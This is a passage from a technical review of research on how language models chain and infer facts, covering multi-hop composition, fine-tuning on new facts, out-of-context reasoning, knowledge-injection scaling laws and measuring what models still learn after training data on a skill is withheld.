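Yao and colleagues tested chains of two, three and four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They invented a small graph of 250 people with 10 relations and a large one of 500 people with 20. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 12 layers, from scratch on every person's facts plus a sample of chained questions, then tested it on other questions of the same length. The base amount was 4,000 questions for the small graph and 20,000 for the large one. This was enough for almost perfect accuracy on two hops, but longer chains needed many times more:

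| Test accuracy (%) by number of training questions | ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 | ×20 | ×50 | ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hops, small graph | 5.7 | 12.6 | 99.9 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 4 hops, small graph | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 hops, large graph | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 94.6 | 100 | – | – |
| 4 hops, large graph | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 100 |

A dash means that the graph has too few possible questions. On the large graph, three hops took 200,000 training questions and four took 2 million. Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops. The increase is clearly steep, but their conclusion rests on three chain lengths and a coarse set of data sizes, and they did not test whether a model could learn two hops from less than the base amount of data.

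The main cause is the number of ways to combine relations, which grows 20-fold with each hop on the large graph. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the base amount of 20,000. But the model doesn't have to see most of the combinations. Training on 200,000 questions, a quarter of those possible, sufficed for three hops, and 2 million of the 16 million possible questions, an eighth, sufficed for four.

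Longer chains also need more layers. On the small graph, a model needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. The researchers swapped a 12-layer model's internal states between questions and showed that it finds the people in the chain one after another in successive layers.

They also proved that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L must satisfy

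L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where k is the number of hops, p the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the network and H its number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. With a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, the bound stays below one layer until chains exceed a million hops. It establishes linear growth in principle, but the evidence that one more hop takes about one more layer comes from the experiments.

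Yao and colleagues reduced the data requirement with a curriculum that began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. On the large graph, the model needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million, along with 132,000 shorter ones. Mixing in the shorter questions from the start helped only modestly, and the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions. The order of the examples can therefore matter as much as their number, although four hops needed more data than three even with a curriculum.

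### People who never appeared in a combination

Most of the chained questions in Yao and colleagues' tests recombined facts that the model had already been trained to chain. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns to chain facts about some people can do the same for others. They invented 100,000 biographies in ordinary English and gave each person a friend and an enemy. For half of the people, pre-training could also include sentences that combined facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". For the other half, it included only their biographies, and their friends and enemies came from the same half.

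Without composed sentences, the model answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second half but only 1% of two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine additions to the pre-training data, eight of which contained composed facts. The best raised two-hop accuracy for the exposed half to 76%. Accuracy for the other half never exceeded 2%, even on questions where the model had learned both underlying facts.

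The format also mattered for the exposed half. Accuracy was 54% when the sentences left out the friend's name and 2% when they included it. Leaving out the name makes the training sentence more like the question, which also omits it.

The 76% may overstate how much the models inferred. The people in this test had not appeared in the question-answering stage, but they were in the half that had appeared in composed sentences during pre-training, so the model could have memorised some of the answers. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% throughout. The researchers suspect that the model learned associations about particular people instead of a reusable way to combine facts.

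### Reaching facts never used in a chain

Two other groups found ways to extend composition to such facts without adding chained examples about them. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on single facts, with no chained examples, and added what they call an identity bridge, a training example for each bridge entity in which the model must repeat that entity. In the simplest task, with one relation per hop, this was enough for nearly perfect two-hop accuracy.

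The explanation is the same preference for a small nuclear norm that lets a model fill in Raul's missing language. A reduced version of the problem shows how it works. Suppose a subject's known fact leads to a bridge entity, and the bridge entity's known fact leads to an answer:

| | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1 | ? |
| Bridge entity | 1, from the identity bridge | 1 |

With the identity bridge, this is the same puzzle as Raul's, so training favours a link from the subject to the answer. Without the identity bridge, the lower left cell is empty too. Filling both empty cells with 1 or both with 0 gives the same norm of 2, so training doesn't favour the link. Lin and colleagues proved that a one-layer model answers two-hop questions correctly with the identity bridge and fails without it.

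This solution is a shortcut because the model learns to associate the subject directly with the answer and skips the intermediate step. Accuracy fell as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine, and the decline was similar for GPT-2 and three more modern designs. With nine relations, a subject has up to nine possible answers, and a direct association does little to indicate which one answers the question. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial parameters recovered much of the lost accuracy.

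Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the chained examples but also showed the model a second copy of each single fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front. The placeholder shifts the fact by one position, which puts its entity where the model represents the bridge entity in a chained question. They used a smaller version of Wang, Yue and colleagues' graph, with 200 entities and 20 relations, and again kept 5% of the facts out of all chains. After a long delay, the model answered all the questions built from these isolated facts, compared with almost none when it was trained without the shifted copies.

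Each part of the method was necessary. When only the isolated facts had shifted copies, the model failed on them, so the facts already used in chains need copies too. When only some of the isolated facts had copies, the model succeeded on only part of the test. Without chained examples, it answered no new two-hop questions, even with an identity bridge. On the full graph of 2,000 entities, the complete method worked more slowly and had not reached full accuracy when training ended.

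Venuto and Venuto conclude that the gap is not a fixed limit of the standard transformer. Their result also weakens the claim that every individual must appear in a composed example. A fact apparently need not appear in one if the model learns it in a form that the second hop can use and other facts connect that form to real chains.

### Thresholds and model size

These curves look more like thresholds than power laws. In Yao and colleagues' three-hop test on the large graph, the error fell from 97.5% to 95.1% as the number of training questions increased fivefold, then to 5.4% when that number doubled. On logarithmic axes, a power law would have a constant slope, but here the slope steepens from about 0.015 to 4.1. The theory of data built from nested rules predicts this S-shape, and predicts that the amount of data at which the error drops grows exponentially with the depth of the rules.

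The thresholds may look sharper than they are because most of the researchers measured accuracy, which can jump while the loss falls gradually. They also stopped training at a fixed point, and grokking shows that a model that fails at first can succeed with more training. In Yao and colleagues' three-hop test, the model's accuracy at step 5,000 was 100% with 400,000 questions but only 10% with 200,000. Some of their failed runs might have succeeded with more training. The failures on isolated second-hop facts are harder to explain this way, since training for 2 million steps made no difference.

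Even if a model can use each fact for inference only after seeing it combined with other facts enough times, its average loss on entailed facts could still fall smoothly. In ordinary text, some facts appear in combinations often and others rarely, so they would reach that threshold at different points. The average loss could then follow a power law, much as in Hutter's theory of rare patterns, though nobody has measured such a curve. The loss would depend on how many combinations the text contains, and adding more isolated facts would not lower it.

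Larger models did not close the gap in these experiments. Models with the GPT-2 architecture and 124 million or 774 million parameters scored 9.2% and 11.0%, respectively, with 40,000 four-hop questions on the small graph, and 96.4% and 99.6% with 80,000. Karmim and colleagues found 1% two-hop accuracy on the unexposed half at both sizes. Wang, Yue and colleagues found that larger models learned in fewer steps but failed on the same questions. The models trained from scratch covered a narrow range of sizes, so much larger ones might behave differently.

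### How artificial the tasks are

Wang, Yue and colleagues trained their models on random facts about invented people. They accept that this is far from practice, but argue that firm conclusions require full control over the training data, because otherwise a model could answer correctly just because a training text stated the answer. When they repeated their experiments with two-token names, the models took longer to generalise but still did so.

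A more specific objection is that many of these studies train models only on the final answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen compared the two kinds of training in a looped model that explicitly passes the bridge entity from one pass to the next. Trained only on answers, their best-behaved version kept at least 96% accuracy on entities it had never seen in chains. Trained on every token, it still recalled both facts but combined them less reliably, with accuracy peaking at 78% on average and then falling. The objection does not apply to Yao and colleagues' training or Karmim and colleagues' pre-training, which both used every token.

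In a November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them two-hop questions about birth years. The prompt contained all the necessary facts, so the models did not have to recall them. Most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models trained on more data may well do better.

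Ordinary text might also help in ways that these experiments exclude. Related facts often appear together in it, and the same fact may appear in many positions and wordings, which could have the same effect as Venuto and Venuto's shifted copies. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether ordinary text can replace explicit examples of composition.

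## New facts taught to pre-trained models

Fine-tuning a pre-trained model on new facts tests inference in a model that already has other knowledge to draw on, unlike one trained from scratch on invented facts. It is a cleaner test than asking a released model about existing facts, because the experimenter decides exactly which new facts the model sees, while it is hard to be sure that pre-training text never stated a particular fact. If the new facts are invented, a right answer about one that the model did not see must come from inference or luck. However, fine-tuning usually uses a small set of short texts, often repeated many times, which is unlike pre-training.

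### Relabelled relations

Mehri and Schütze start from a relation that the model learned in pre-training, such as the continent of each place, and replace each possible answer with a random animal. If Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the label for Paris is "crab" and the label for Tokyo is "zebra". They fine-tune the model on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and test it on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should answer "crab" for Munich if it links the new labels to what it already learned about both cities. This is statistical generalisation because nothing guarantees that the labels follow continents, but a model that found the pattern and had learned each place's continent could get every answer right.

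The training sentences describe a novel in which each entry in a book has an animal emblem, so they don't contradict anything the model knows. Each place appears in four wordings over 20 epochs, 80 times in all, and the test uses a fifth wording. By the end of training, every model got its training facts right, so too little training does not explain the errors on the other places.

Mehri and Schütze ran this experiment on 70 relations and 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The relations include company headquarters and town populations, the latter sorted into five bands. Of the 770 fine-tuned models, only 13 labelled every held-out subject correctly. Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if the model can use it to generalise beyond recalling it, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it in the task at hand.

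Allen-Zhu and Li found an extreme case of inert facts in an earlier part of their series. They pre-trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of these people. The models could answer almost none of the questions about the other half, although they had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, in one version after 1,350 exposures to each person. These questions only asked for facts in the biographies, so memorising a fact does not guarantee even that a model can state it when asked. Varying the wording of the biographies during pre-training helped.

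### What linear readability predicts

Mehri and Schütze suspected that whether a fact is active depends on how the model stores it. As a pre-trained model processes "Paris is located in", it represents Paris as a vector, a long list of numbers. A relation is linearly readable if weighted sums of those numbers are enough to identify the right answer. In that case, flat boundaries separate the vectors for European places from those for Asian places.

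They measured this before fine-tuning with a linear probe, which is a small classifier:

1. Take the model's vector at the last token of the subject's name.
2. Reduce it to 16 numbers, along the directions in which the subjects differ most, and rescale each to the same variance.
3. Compute a score for each answer from Wz + b, where z holds the 16 numbers and W and b are fitted constants, and choose the answer with the highest score.
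4. Fit the probe on nine-tenths of the fine-tuning subjects, test it on the remaining tenth, and rotate until every subject has had a turn.

The final measure is the probe's accuracy, averaged so that each answer counts equally, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. It excludes the subjects later used to test generalisation.

The table gives the correlations with generalisation across the 70 relations, as a range over the 11 models. One control is recall, the pre-trained model's accuracy on the original relation. The other three are the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects and how often the subjects occur in a large pre-training corpus.

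| Predictor of generalisation | Controlling for | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability | all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Without controls, linear readability accounts for 76% to 85% of the variation between relations. The choice of labels made little difference on a 2-billion-parameter model, where the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when Mehri and Schütze replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories.

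They also checked what could have predicted the fine-tuned models' errors. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, they translated the label back into the original answer, Asia, and checked which explanations predicted it. They did this for 37,571 errors, splitting the credit when several explanations predicted the same wrong answer. The probe's three highest-ranked answers got 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% after they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. The pre-trained model's own three highest-ranked answers got 11.5%, compared with 7.3%. The fine-tuned models tend to make the same mistakes as the probe, but the two explanations together get credit for only a third of the errors.

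Some of the correlation is expected, because the probe and the fine-tuned model learn the same grouping from the same subjects, under different labels, and both are tested on subjects they did not train on. Both should do well when the grouping is easy to learn from a limited set of examples. Recall involves no such learning, so it is at a disadvantage as a predictor. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning works much like fitting a linear classifier to the vectors a model already has, but weaker evidence that linear readability causes generalisation. One could test causation by changing how readable a relation is, perhaps by further pre-training, and checking whether generalisation changes too. The finding still adds a condition to the theory that training fills in Raul's missing language from other people in his city, because it suggests that the model has to store the shared fact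 in a usable form.

Model size made no clear difference to the correlation, which was 0.90 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 0.92 for a 2-billion-parameter model. This only means that within each model, the readable relations are the ones that generalise. A larger model could still have more readable relations and get more of the held-out facts right. Comparing accuracy across these 11 models would not show whether size has this effect, because most come from different developers and they differ in much more than size.

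### From a new fact to its implications

Some new facts entail others when combined with what a model already knows. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) gives the example of a model that is fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then correctly answers "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city.

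Feng and colleagues explain the result with extractive structures, which are sets of model components that work together. Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components use the question to query the stored fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved information into the implication, in this case going from Tokyo to Japanese.

Fine-tuning on a sentence about where John Doe lives creates little pressure to build the upstream and downstream components, so they presumably exist already. Feng and colleagues propose that they form during pre-training, when the model encounters an implication of a fact it has already learned, because retrieving the stored fact can lower the loss. If the implication comes first, the model has no stored fact to retrieve and can only memorise the implication.

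This hypothesis makes two testable predictions. First, a model should learn an extractive structure only if the facts precede their implications in training. Second, researchers should be able to transfer the structure by grafting weights, making a model predict implications that are false in the real world. Feng and colleagues confirmed both effects in OLMo, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models. Because they intervened on the training order and the weights, their results are stronger evidence about causes than a correlation with a probe. All four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the experiments cannot show whether scale affects the results.

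The example also fits the results for models trained from scratch, which can learn to use an isolated fact as the first hop of a chain but not as the second. John Doe's city is the first hop, and the model had already learned the second in pre-training. Feng and colleagues found that models can learn new facts in both early and late layers, and that learning in early layers leads to a different form of generalisation from learning in late ones.

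*Dynamic Weight Grafting* copies selected weights from a fine-tuned model into its pre-trained original to find how models recall facts learned in fine-tuning. It finds two routes. In the first, the model adds the new information while it processes the entity's name, such as "Zendaya" in a sentence about her co-stars. In the second, it retrieves the information at the last position before the answer. Some cases need both routes, while in others either is enough.

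### Evidence scattered over many documents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that no single training text contains. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place with an uninformative label such as "City 50337". No document identifies the place, but the distances together imply that it is Paris.

This is a case of out-of-context reasoning. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for a model's ability to recall facts from training and apply them to a prompt not directly related to them. The model does this without writing out intermediate steps. In the inductive form that Treutlein and colleagues studied, the model must combine many observations into one conclusion.

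Their experiment used five hidden places and trained the model for one epoch, with 5,045 examples for each place. They added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not copy the location of a nearby city. Its distance estimates for other distant cities were off by 283 kilometres on average. They were worse for cities nearer than 2,000 kilometres, because these training examples included no distances that short. The model also named the hidden city, its country and a typical food correctly more often than a baseline that used the labels of other places.

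Four other tasks gave similar results. Models could tell from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased. They could write down a function from pairs of its inputs and outputs, and compute its inverse. They also inferred the values of hidden logical variables, and the pair of functions that produced a mixture of outputs. Success was unreliable, though, and the model failed altogether on some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them.

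More observations should help, because each one narrows down the answer. An ideal learner's excess loss on a biased coin after n flips is about 1/(2n) nats, so measuring a fine-tuned model's excess loss at different values of n would show how far fine-tuning falls short of ideal. Treutlein and colleagues left the number of examples needed for future work.

Models can also infer how much to trust a source. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two fictitious news outlets' conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots, and on statements that showed which outlet was right about some of them. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model agreed with it on 92% of the remaining chatbots. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as inferring a hypothesis, here that the source is reliable, from the claims that turned out to be true.

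### The same facts in the prompt

In-context learning is an alternative to fine-tuning that puts the training texts in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Treutlein and colleagues tried this with up to 200 examples, and GPT-3.5 did worse than with fine-tuning on every task. But Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that in-context learning worked better than fine-tuning for facts that follow logically from others.

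The first experiment tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the invented celebrities from the research on the reversal curse. The model had to match a description to one of four names. The training texts always gave the correct name before its description. The model's accuracy was almost perfect with the whole training set in the prompt, but near zero after fine-tuning on the same texts, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever description it was given, the fine-tuned model always chose a name that had followed some description in its training data.

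Lampinen and colleagues then built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with invented ones and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. With the real words restored, one document might state that dogs are mammals and another that mammals are warm-blooded, and the test question would be whether dogs are warm-blooded. In-context learning again did better on reversals and on deductions like this one, but by a smaller margin.

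On this richer set of facts, fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think that related facts helped. If the training data states that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the wings are a clue that eagles are birds. A model may therefore be able to infer an entailed fact statistically when it cannot do so by logic, provided that it has enough related facts. In the hardest test, the model was given only the larger group that a new category belonged to and had to infer everything else. Supporting facts were scarce in this test, and neither method did well.

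Prompting a model to write out the implications of the training documents, then adding these to the training data, improved the results of fine-tuning. In many cases, fine-tuning then did better than in-context learning. The model could infer the implications when prompted, but fine-tuning on the original documents alone had not led it to do so.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks and models differed. Locating Paris requires averaging thousands of noisy distances, and the prompt held at most 200 of them. Reversing a fact requires only one exact statement, which the prompt contained. How well in-context learning works also depends on the model. On some tests, including deductions, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

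### Larger models and longer pre-training

Berglund and colleagues provided early evidence that larger models make better use of new facts. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked the models to reply as Pangolin to an English question that did not mention German. When the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 different paraphrases instead of repetitions, it reached 17%. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, which required combining two new facts, the best model scored 9%.

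Accuracy rose with size across four GPT-3 models and two LLaMA models. Some of this increase has little to do with inference, because the smaller models also did worse when the prompt described the tasks. But even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, and they improved less at acting on them. These models are now far out of date, and their scores are too low to show much about the shape of any curve.

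*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared two sizes of OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. The researchers resumed pre-training and inserted passages about invented entities into the data, most of them ten times, 100 steps apart. They then tracked the log probability the model assigned to 1,800 test phrases. Some phrases completed a sentence copied from a passage, some completed a reworded sentence, and some required the model to combine several sentences.

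After each exposure, the log probability of the right phrase jumped and then declined. The jump was largest for copied sentences and smallest for phrases that combined several sentences. It was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it did not grow with further pre-training. Versions trained on 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens gained about equally from each exposure, even with the same learning rate.

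Chang and colleagues conclude that a larger model gains more from each exposure to a fact, whereas more data helps by exposing the model to more facts, more often. The comparison may understate the value of pre-training, though, since pre-training teaches a model very little about invented entities. For a real place like Munich, more pre-training could make the relevant knowledge easier to build on.

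They also describe forgetting as a power law. They define R as the share of the gain in log probability that remains t steps after the last peak, and fit

R(t₂) − R(t₁) = −a · log(t₂/t₁).

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the constant a was between 0.14 and 0.26. It was usually smallest for phrases that combine several sentences, so the model learned these inferences most slowly but also forgot them slowly.

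By this formula, R falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps and reaches zero after a finite number of them, whereas a power law never reaches zero. The power law applies to the probability of the phrase, because R is based on log probability. The loss rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so its curve has a different form from Kaplan's laws.

Chang and colleagues infer that there may be a learnability threshold. If a fact recurs so rarely that what the model gains from each exposure fades before the next, the gains never add up, however long pre-training lasts. Training with batches one-sixteenth of the usual size sped up forgetting, which would leave more of the rare facts unlearned.

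### Power laws for knowledge injection

*Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) fits power laws to the loss on questions about facts and entities that were absent from fine-tuning. The training set has 1.25 million questions built from Wikidata, each of which chains one to four facts. One such question might be "Where was the head of government of Marie Curie's country born?"

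One test used 10,000 questions from the same subject areas as the training questions. Three others used questions from philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, subjects the researchers had excluded from training. These questions came in the original style, reworded and as multiple choice.

They compared three ways of training Qwen2.5 models. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone. The third method uses a hypernetwork, a second network that reads a few facts and generates the added weights for the frozen main model. In each case the loss roughly followed a power law in the size of the main model:

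| Exponent for model size | Sizes | Same subjects | New subjects | New subjects, reworded | New subjects, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork | 5, up to 14 billion | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.107 | 0.171 |
| LoRA | 5, up to 14 billion | 0.250 | 0.151 | 0.083 | 0.119 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4, up to 7 billion | 0.249 | 0.183 | 0.069 | 0.101 |

These formulas have no floor on the loss, so they are best compared with Kaplan's law for model size, which has none either. With an exponent of 0.226, doubling the model's size multiplies the loss by 0.86, compared with 0.95 under Kaplan's law. On reworded questions, the factors are 0.93 to 0.95, much closer to Kaplan's.

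Dhankhar and colleagues emphasise that the hypernetwork's exponents are the steepest on new subjects. But each exponent is fitted to only four or five models, without error bars, and the smallest model lies clearly above the hypernetwork's fitted line. The difference between exponents of 0.184 and 0.183 is too small to be meaningful. The hypernetwork's advantage is larger on reworded and multiple-choice questions, where it is at least plausible.

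A more serious problem is that most of the right answers must draw on what Qwen2.5 had already learned in pre-training. None of the entities in the tests appeared in the training questions, and facts about other people do little to determine where someone was born. Dhankhar and colleagues report that the original model was about 4.8% more accurate on the three new subjects than on the others, which they attribute to stronger prior knowledge. For LoRA and full fine-tuning, the exponents probably reflect how much more a larger model already knew, and how well it learned to answer in the required form.

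The hypernetwork's results are also hard to interpret. Dhankhar and colleagues state that none of the three methods had access to the facts during testing, but elsewhere they describe the hypernetwork as using the injected facts at inference time. If it received the relevant fact with each test question, its loss would partly measure how well it could read that fact from its input, as well as what it knew.

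They also report a power law in the number of facts that accompany each question, with an exponent of 0.080 on the same subjects. Each question came with 2 to 52 facts, only one of them relevant, and the set of training questions stayed the same. This is a different law from that of Lu and colleagues, despite the similar description.

One of their experiments did need a floor. It varied the rank of LoRA, which sets the number of added weights, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. By the fitted curve, increasing the rank from 2 to 64 lowers the loss on the same subjects only from 0.59 to 0.54 nats, and the floor is 0.537. Either the model or the data can limit how far the loss falls. Here the floor cannot be the uncertainty in the facts themselves, because LoRA's law for model size predicts a loss of about 0.32 nats for a 14-billion-parameter model.

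### Which curves are scaling laws

Only Dhankhar and colleagues fitted laws for how the loss on new questions depends on model size. Chang and colleagues fitted a curve for forgetting over time. The other evidence on scale consists of comparisons, most of them between two or three models:

| Study | What varied | Values compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhankhar and colleagues | Size of the main model | 4 or 5 | Power laws without a floor |
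| Dhankhar and colleagues | Rank of LoRA | 6 | Power law with a floor |
| Chang and colleagues | Steps since the last exposure | Continuous range | Log probability falls with the logarithm of time |
| Chang and colleagues | Model size | 2 | Larger gain per exposure in the larger model |
| Chang and colleagues | Amount of pre-training | 3 | No clear change in gain per exposure |
| Berglund and colleagues | Model size | 4 GPT-3, 2 LLaMA | Higher accuracy in larger models |
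| Treutlein and colleagues | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 2 | Higher accuracy with GPT-4 |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Model size | 2 | In-context learning weaker in the smaller model |
| Mehri and Schütze | Model, including its size | 11 | Similar correlation in all models |

None of these experiments measured how the loss on unseen facts falls as the number of related training facts grows, the relationship Lu and colleagues' law describes. Researchers could measure this with relabelled relations by fine-tuning models of several sizes from one family on 5, 10, 20 and more places per continent, then testing the loss on the remaining places. Repeating this for relations with high and low linear readability would show whether readability changes the exponent, the floor or only the height of the curve.

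## Withholding data and measuring what larger models still learn

Developers who worry that a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system can remove the relevant text before training. How well this works depends partly on whether the model can infer the removed facts from the remaining data, as models in the fine-tuning experiments inferred a hidden city from scattered distances. If it can, a model might still work out those facts as its general abilities improve. Filtering experiments test this in pre-training, using a second model trained on the unfiltered data as a control.

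Researchers can track whether filtered models get better at the withheld topic as they grow, or how far each one trails an unfiltered model of the same size. Ability and the gap can both increase at once, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and from its reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Moonshot reports that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from inference, because good general programming skills help on such a test and some hacking material may have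 slipped through.

### Thinning the targets for one skill

Marosi and Antal used a more controlled method, target thinning. It keeps all the text as input but trains the model to predict only a fraction f of a skill's targets, the tokens that teach that skill.

The main example is king safety in chess. The models read games as sequences of moves and learn to predict the next one. In about 7% of positions, a player's king is under attack, or "in check", and the rules require a move that ends the attack. A model's competence is the probability it gives to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gives to legal replies and moves that leave the king under attack.

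A model with 9.7 million parameters and 10% of the targets reached a competence of 0.70 only after its background loss, which measures general progress, had fallen 0.40 nats further than it had for a model with all the targets. Removing an equal number of random targets caused no delay. Across models from 9.7 million to 3.0 billion parameters, keeping only 10% of the targets delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats, depending on the competence level and the model. A tenfold increase in size changed the delay by at most 0.03 nats.

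### Corpus support

The size of the delay depends on how much a model learns about the skill from the rest of the data. Marosi and Antal call this corpus support, or τ, and measure it relative to what the skill's own targets add.

Their derivation treats a model's prediction as a weighted average of similar training examples. The skill's own targets have weight f, and the other examples have a fixed weight. Since the skill's targets are all legal replies, only the other examples give any probability to unsafe moves. The odds of a legal reply, meaning its probability divided by that of an unsafe move, then rise in a straight line with f:

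odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0).

Here odds(1) comes from a model with all the targets and odds(0) from a model with none, both at the same background loss. These two models also determine τ:

odds(0) / odds(1) = τ / (1 + τ).

Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and substituting the second gives odds(f)/odds(1) = (f + τ)/(1 + τ). Thinning therefore shifts the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, by

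ln((f + τ)/(1 + τ)).

In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85 nats. For a model that keeps 10% of the targets, the shift is ln(0.25/1.15), or about −1.5, at the higher loss and ln(0.115/1.015), or about −2.2, at the lower one:

| Share of targets kept | Shift in log odds at τ = 0.15 | Shift in log odds at τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.94 | −1.17 |
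| 10% | −1.53 | −2.18 |
| None | −2.04 | −4.21 |

If a model with all the targets gives a legal reply a probability of 90%, a log-odds shift of −1.53 lowers it to 66% and a shift of −2.18 lowers it to about 50%. The formula applies to single positions. Competence pools many positions, and its log odds shift only 0.55 to 0.67 times as much.

Although τ fell, general progress improved the withheld skill even without direct examples. As the background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the overall odds of a legal reply grew 1.5-fold for the model with no targets and fivefold for the model with all of them.

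The formula predicts the thinned models well, even though τ comes only from models trained with all or none of the targets. The typical error in log odds was 0.039 for 15 thinned models with 9.7 million parameters and 0.089 for four with 64 million, one of which was trained with only 1% of the targets. A version of the formula that ignored the rest of the data had errors of 0.92 for the smaller models and 1.59 for the larger ones.

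The formula is less accurate outside chess. Marosi and Antal also tested it on the board game Othello, text codes for molecules, nested brackets and subject–verb agreement in web text. Its errors were 0.26 to 0.80 for five of these skills and 1.7 for a bracket skill. Fitting two parameters at each background loss reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42, so the general shape seems to carry over better than the exact formula.

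Much of the support in chess came from closely related positions. In some positions, the king is not in check but certain moves would expose it to attack. Removing the targets in these positions cut τ by 63%, whereas removing random groups of positions cut it by 33% or 19%, close to the groups' shares of all positions. Some skills get almost no support. In the molecule codes, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes, and a model trained without any of these targets gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004.

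### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

At a given background loss, τ showed no trend with model size. But larger models can reach lower background losses, where τ is smaller and the gap is wider. Researchers can therefore use small models to predict how withholding data will affect a large one.

Marosi and Antal measured how chess models of up to 431 million parameters respond to thinning, and used the results to predict the response of models with 1.28 and 3.0 billion parameters. The median errors in log odds were between 0.026 and 0.040 in tests on model sizes, shares of targets and training schedules left out of the fit. For web text, they used models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the delays of six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, with a mean error of 0.058 nats.

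Each forecast starts from the larger model's curve with no targets removed and predicts only the effect of removing some. A developer who didn't want to train an unfiltered large model would have to forecast that curve too. This seems feasible for the skills in the study, because curves fitted to small models predicted the competence of other models, including larger ones, with a median error of 0.031 in log odds.

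As with the scaling laws for pre-training, results from small models can be used to predict results from larger ones. Unlike Lu and colleagues' law, this result relates a withheld skill to general progress and does not measure how inference improves as the number of related facts grows.

### Rules inferred without examples

With target thinning, the text still contains the replies to check, so a model could learn from them. To rule this out, Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without any checks and tested them on the first check in each of about 1,700 new games.

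These models put 45% to 52% of their probability on legal replies, compared with 85% to 91% for models trained on ordinary games with all the targets. But they ranked the legal replies nearly as well, putting the move actually played first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for the other models. They had learned from ordinary play how to judge moves, but often failed to apply the rule that a check must be answered.

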